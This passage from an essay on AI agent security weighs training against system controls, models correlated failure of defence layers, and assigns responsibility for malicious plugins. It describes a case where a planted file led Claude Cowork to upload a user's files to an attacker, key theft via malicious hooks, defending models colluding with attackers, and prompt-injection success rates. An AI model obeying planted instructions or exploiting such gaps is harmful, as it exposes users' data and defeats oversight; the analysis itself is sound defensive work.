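The choice of conferences matters more, because the count omits security conferences, where researchers publish much of their work on permissions, sandboxes and software flaws. Including them would probably narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much. Security conferences also publish work on training. Li and Zhao cite a USENIX Security paper on training models to resist planted instructions. The count also ends in 2025, before most of the studies of hooks, relays and compaction described earlier.

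The count is good evidence that machine learning conferences favour training, but it is weak evidence about the whole field. Ng and colleagues note that several important safeguards appear mainly in product documentation and technical reports. The count also can't show the right balance, because a single well-designed permission check might prevent more harm than a dozen papers.

### Whether the layers fail together

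Dung and Mai offer a better way to decide what research is worth adding, which is to check whether a new defence fails in the same conditions as the existing ones. If ten defences each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they still all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

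Real defences are probably somewhere in between. For two defences with failure probabilities *p* and *q* and correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If *p* and *q* are both 0.1, the probability that both failures occur is 0.01 when they are independent and 0.055 when their correlation ρ is 0.5. In the correlated case, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk more than fivefold.

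Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as early deception by a model or a sudden jump in capability. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and supervising a strong model with a weaker one) might all fail under the same five conditions. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It doesn't compare training with system controls, though they consider monitoring and similar measures promising because these work so differently from training.

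Different methods can still fail for the same reason. The ability that lets a misaligned agent plan an escape also helps it find a flaw in the sandbox. In the phishing exercise, an approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had already trusted the email. The layers may also become more alike, since OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model shares the attacking model's blind spots or colludes with it, the system layer loses much of its independence.

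A network block enforced by ordinary code doesn't depend on the model's judgement or the user's. It can still have bugs, but a phishing email doesn't make them more likely. Research on such controls therefore adds more protection than research on another safeguard that relies on the same model.

### How much custom code a system needs

Ordinary code keeps its advantage only while people can check it, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a program's size is a poor measure of how easily they can. The established components Anthropic used to isolate agents, including the virtual machine software, held up. A proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed, although it was almost certainly a much smaller program.

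The proxy let Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to run. A malicious file in a user's folder led Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account at that address. The proxy checked the destination as designed and allowed the upload. Anthropic fixed this by adding more custom code, in the form of another proxy that also checks which session a request belongs to.

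Practical needs also increase how much of the system users have to trust. Anthropic first ran local tool servers inside Cowork's virtual machine, then moved them out because they were hard to audit there and broke when the virtual machine's software changed. They now run on the user's computer like any other program the user installs. If each new feature adds an exception like this, the system's guarantees will cover less, and more will depend on the model. Developers could limit this by sharing a few well-tested components instead of each writing their own.

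### Who answers for an extension

A malicious plugin involves its publisher, a harness developer, the user or employer who installed it, and often a marketplace. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Großmann wants anyone who deploys agents or gives them resources to remain identifiable and accountable. Neither principle settles who is responsible for a malicious plugin, because each party controls a different step.

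Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises users to test any others in a sandbox before giving them real data. It distinguishes local tools, which a user can inspect and pin to one version, from remote tools, which their operators can change at any time after approval. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic asks the government to describe good vetting practices and opposes prescriptive technical mandates. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell harnesses as well as models, so they have a commercial interest in how much of this responsibility falls on their customers.

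The harness developer should be responsible for silent updates, because every update passes through the harness before it runs and the user may never learn that it arrived. Marketplaces can reasonably be held responsible for what they list, and users for what they install from elsewhere after a clear warning. This division would also give harness developers a reason to fund missing research, such as measuring how often a reviewing model catches a malicious update.

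### Dividing by what each part can see

These arguments suggest that the system is responsible for whatever the model can't see or block, the model for judgement within its authority, and both for the interface, meaning the information they pass to each other. The table applies this general rule to two hard cases.

| Case | Step | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules lost in compaction | Store the user's exact words | System |
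| | Recognise that a sentence is a standing rule | Model |
| | Mark current rules clearly in the context | Both |
| | Follow the rules, and ask when one may be missing | Model |
| Plugin review | Stop new code from loading without approval | System |
| | Judge whether the code fits its description | Model |
| | Show the reviewer all the code, and report its doubts to the user | Both |
| | Limit the plugin's access to files and the network | System |

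The compaction case works only if the rule applies to single steps, because the model can see the user's instruction when it writes the summary but perhaps not when it acts. Training helps with the model's steps. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer, although the company gives no figures and doesn't mention compaction. The interface has had less attention. After removing older text, a harness could notify the model, and developers could train models to check for missing permissions whenever they're notified.

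Plugin review shows a weakness in the rule, because what a model can see depends on how engineers build the harness. Plugin updates are the system's problem if the harness hides them, but they seem to become the model's problem if the harness shows them to a model. A developer could then shift the blame by adding a reviewer model. Responsibility in such cases has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The theft of keys can't be undone, so the system should block new code by default and treat the model's verdict as advice.

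A rough calculation shows why advice and approval aren't enough. Suppose a review catches a fraction *d* of malicious hooks, users approve a fraction *a* of the rest, and an approved session-start hook succeeds 95% of the time. The theft then succeeds with probability

(1 − *d*) × *a* × 0.95.

With the scanners that Li and colleagues tested, *d* would be about 0.53. If users approved malicious hooks as readily as other requests, *a* would be 0.93 and the theft would still succeed 42% of the time. A favourable review might also make users less careful, which would raise *a*. The system therefore still has to limit the plugin's access.

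Reviewing a plugin's code also doesn't cover the content it later brings in. Anthropic notes that a connector can pass every malware check and then load a document with planted instructions into the model's context. Only the model can judge that text while reading it, and even well-trained models sometimes misjudge it. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.
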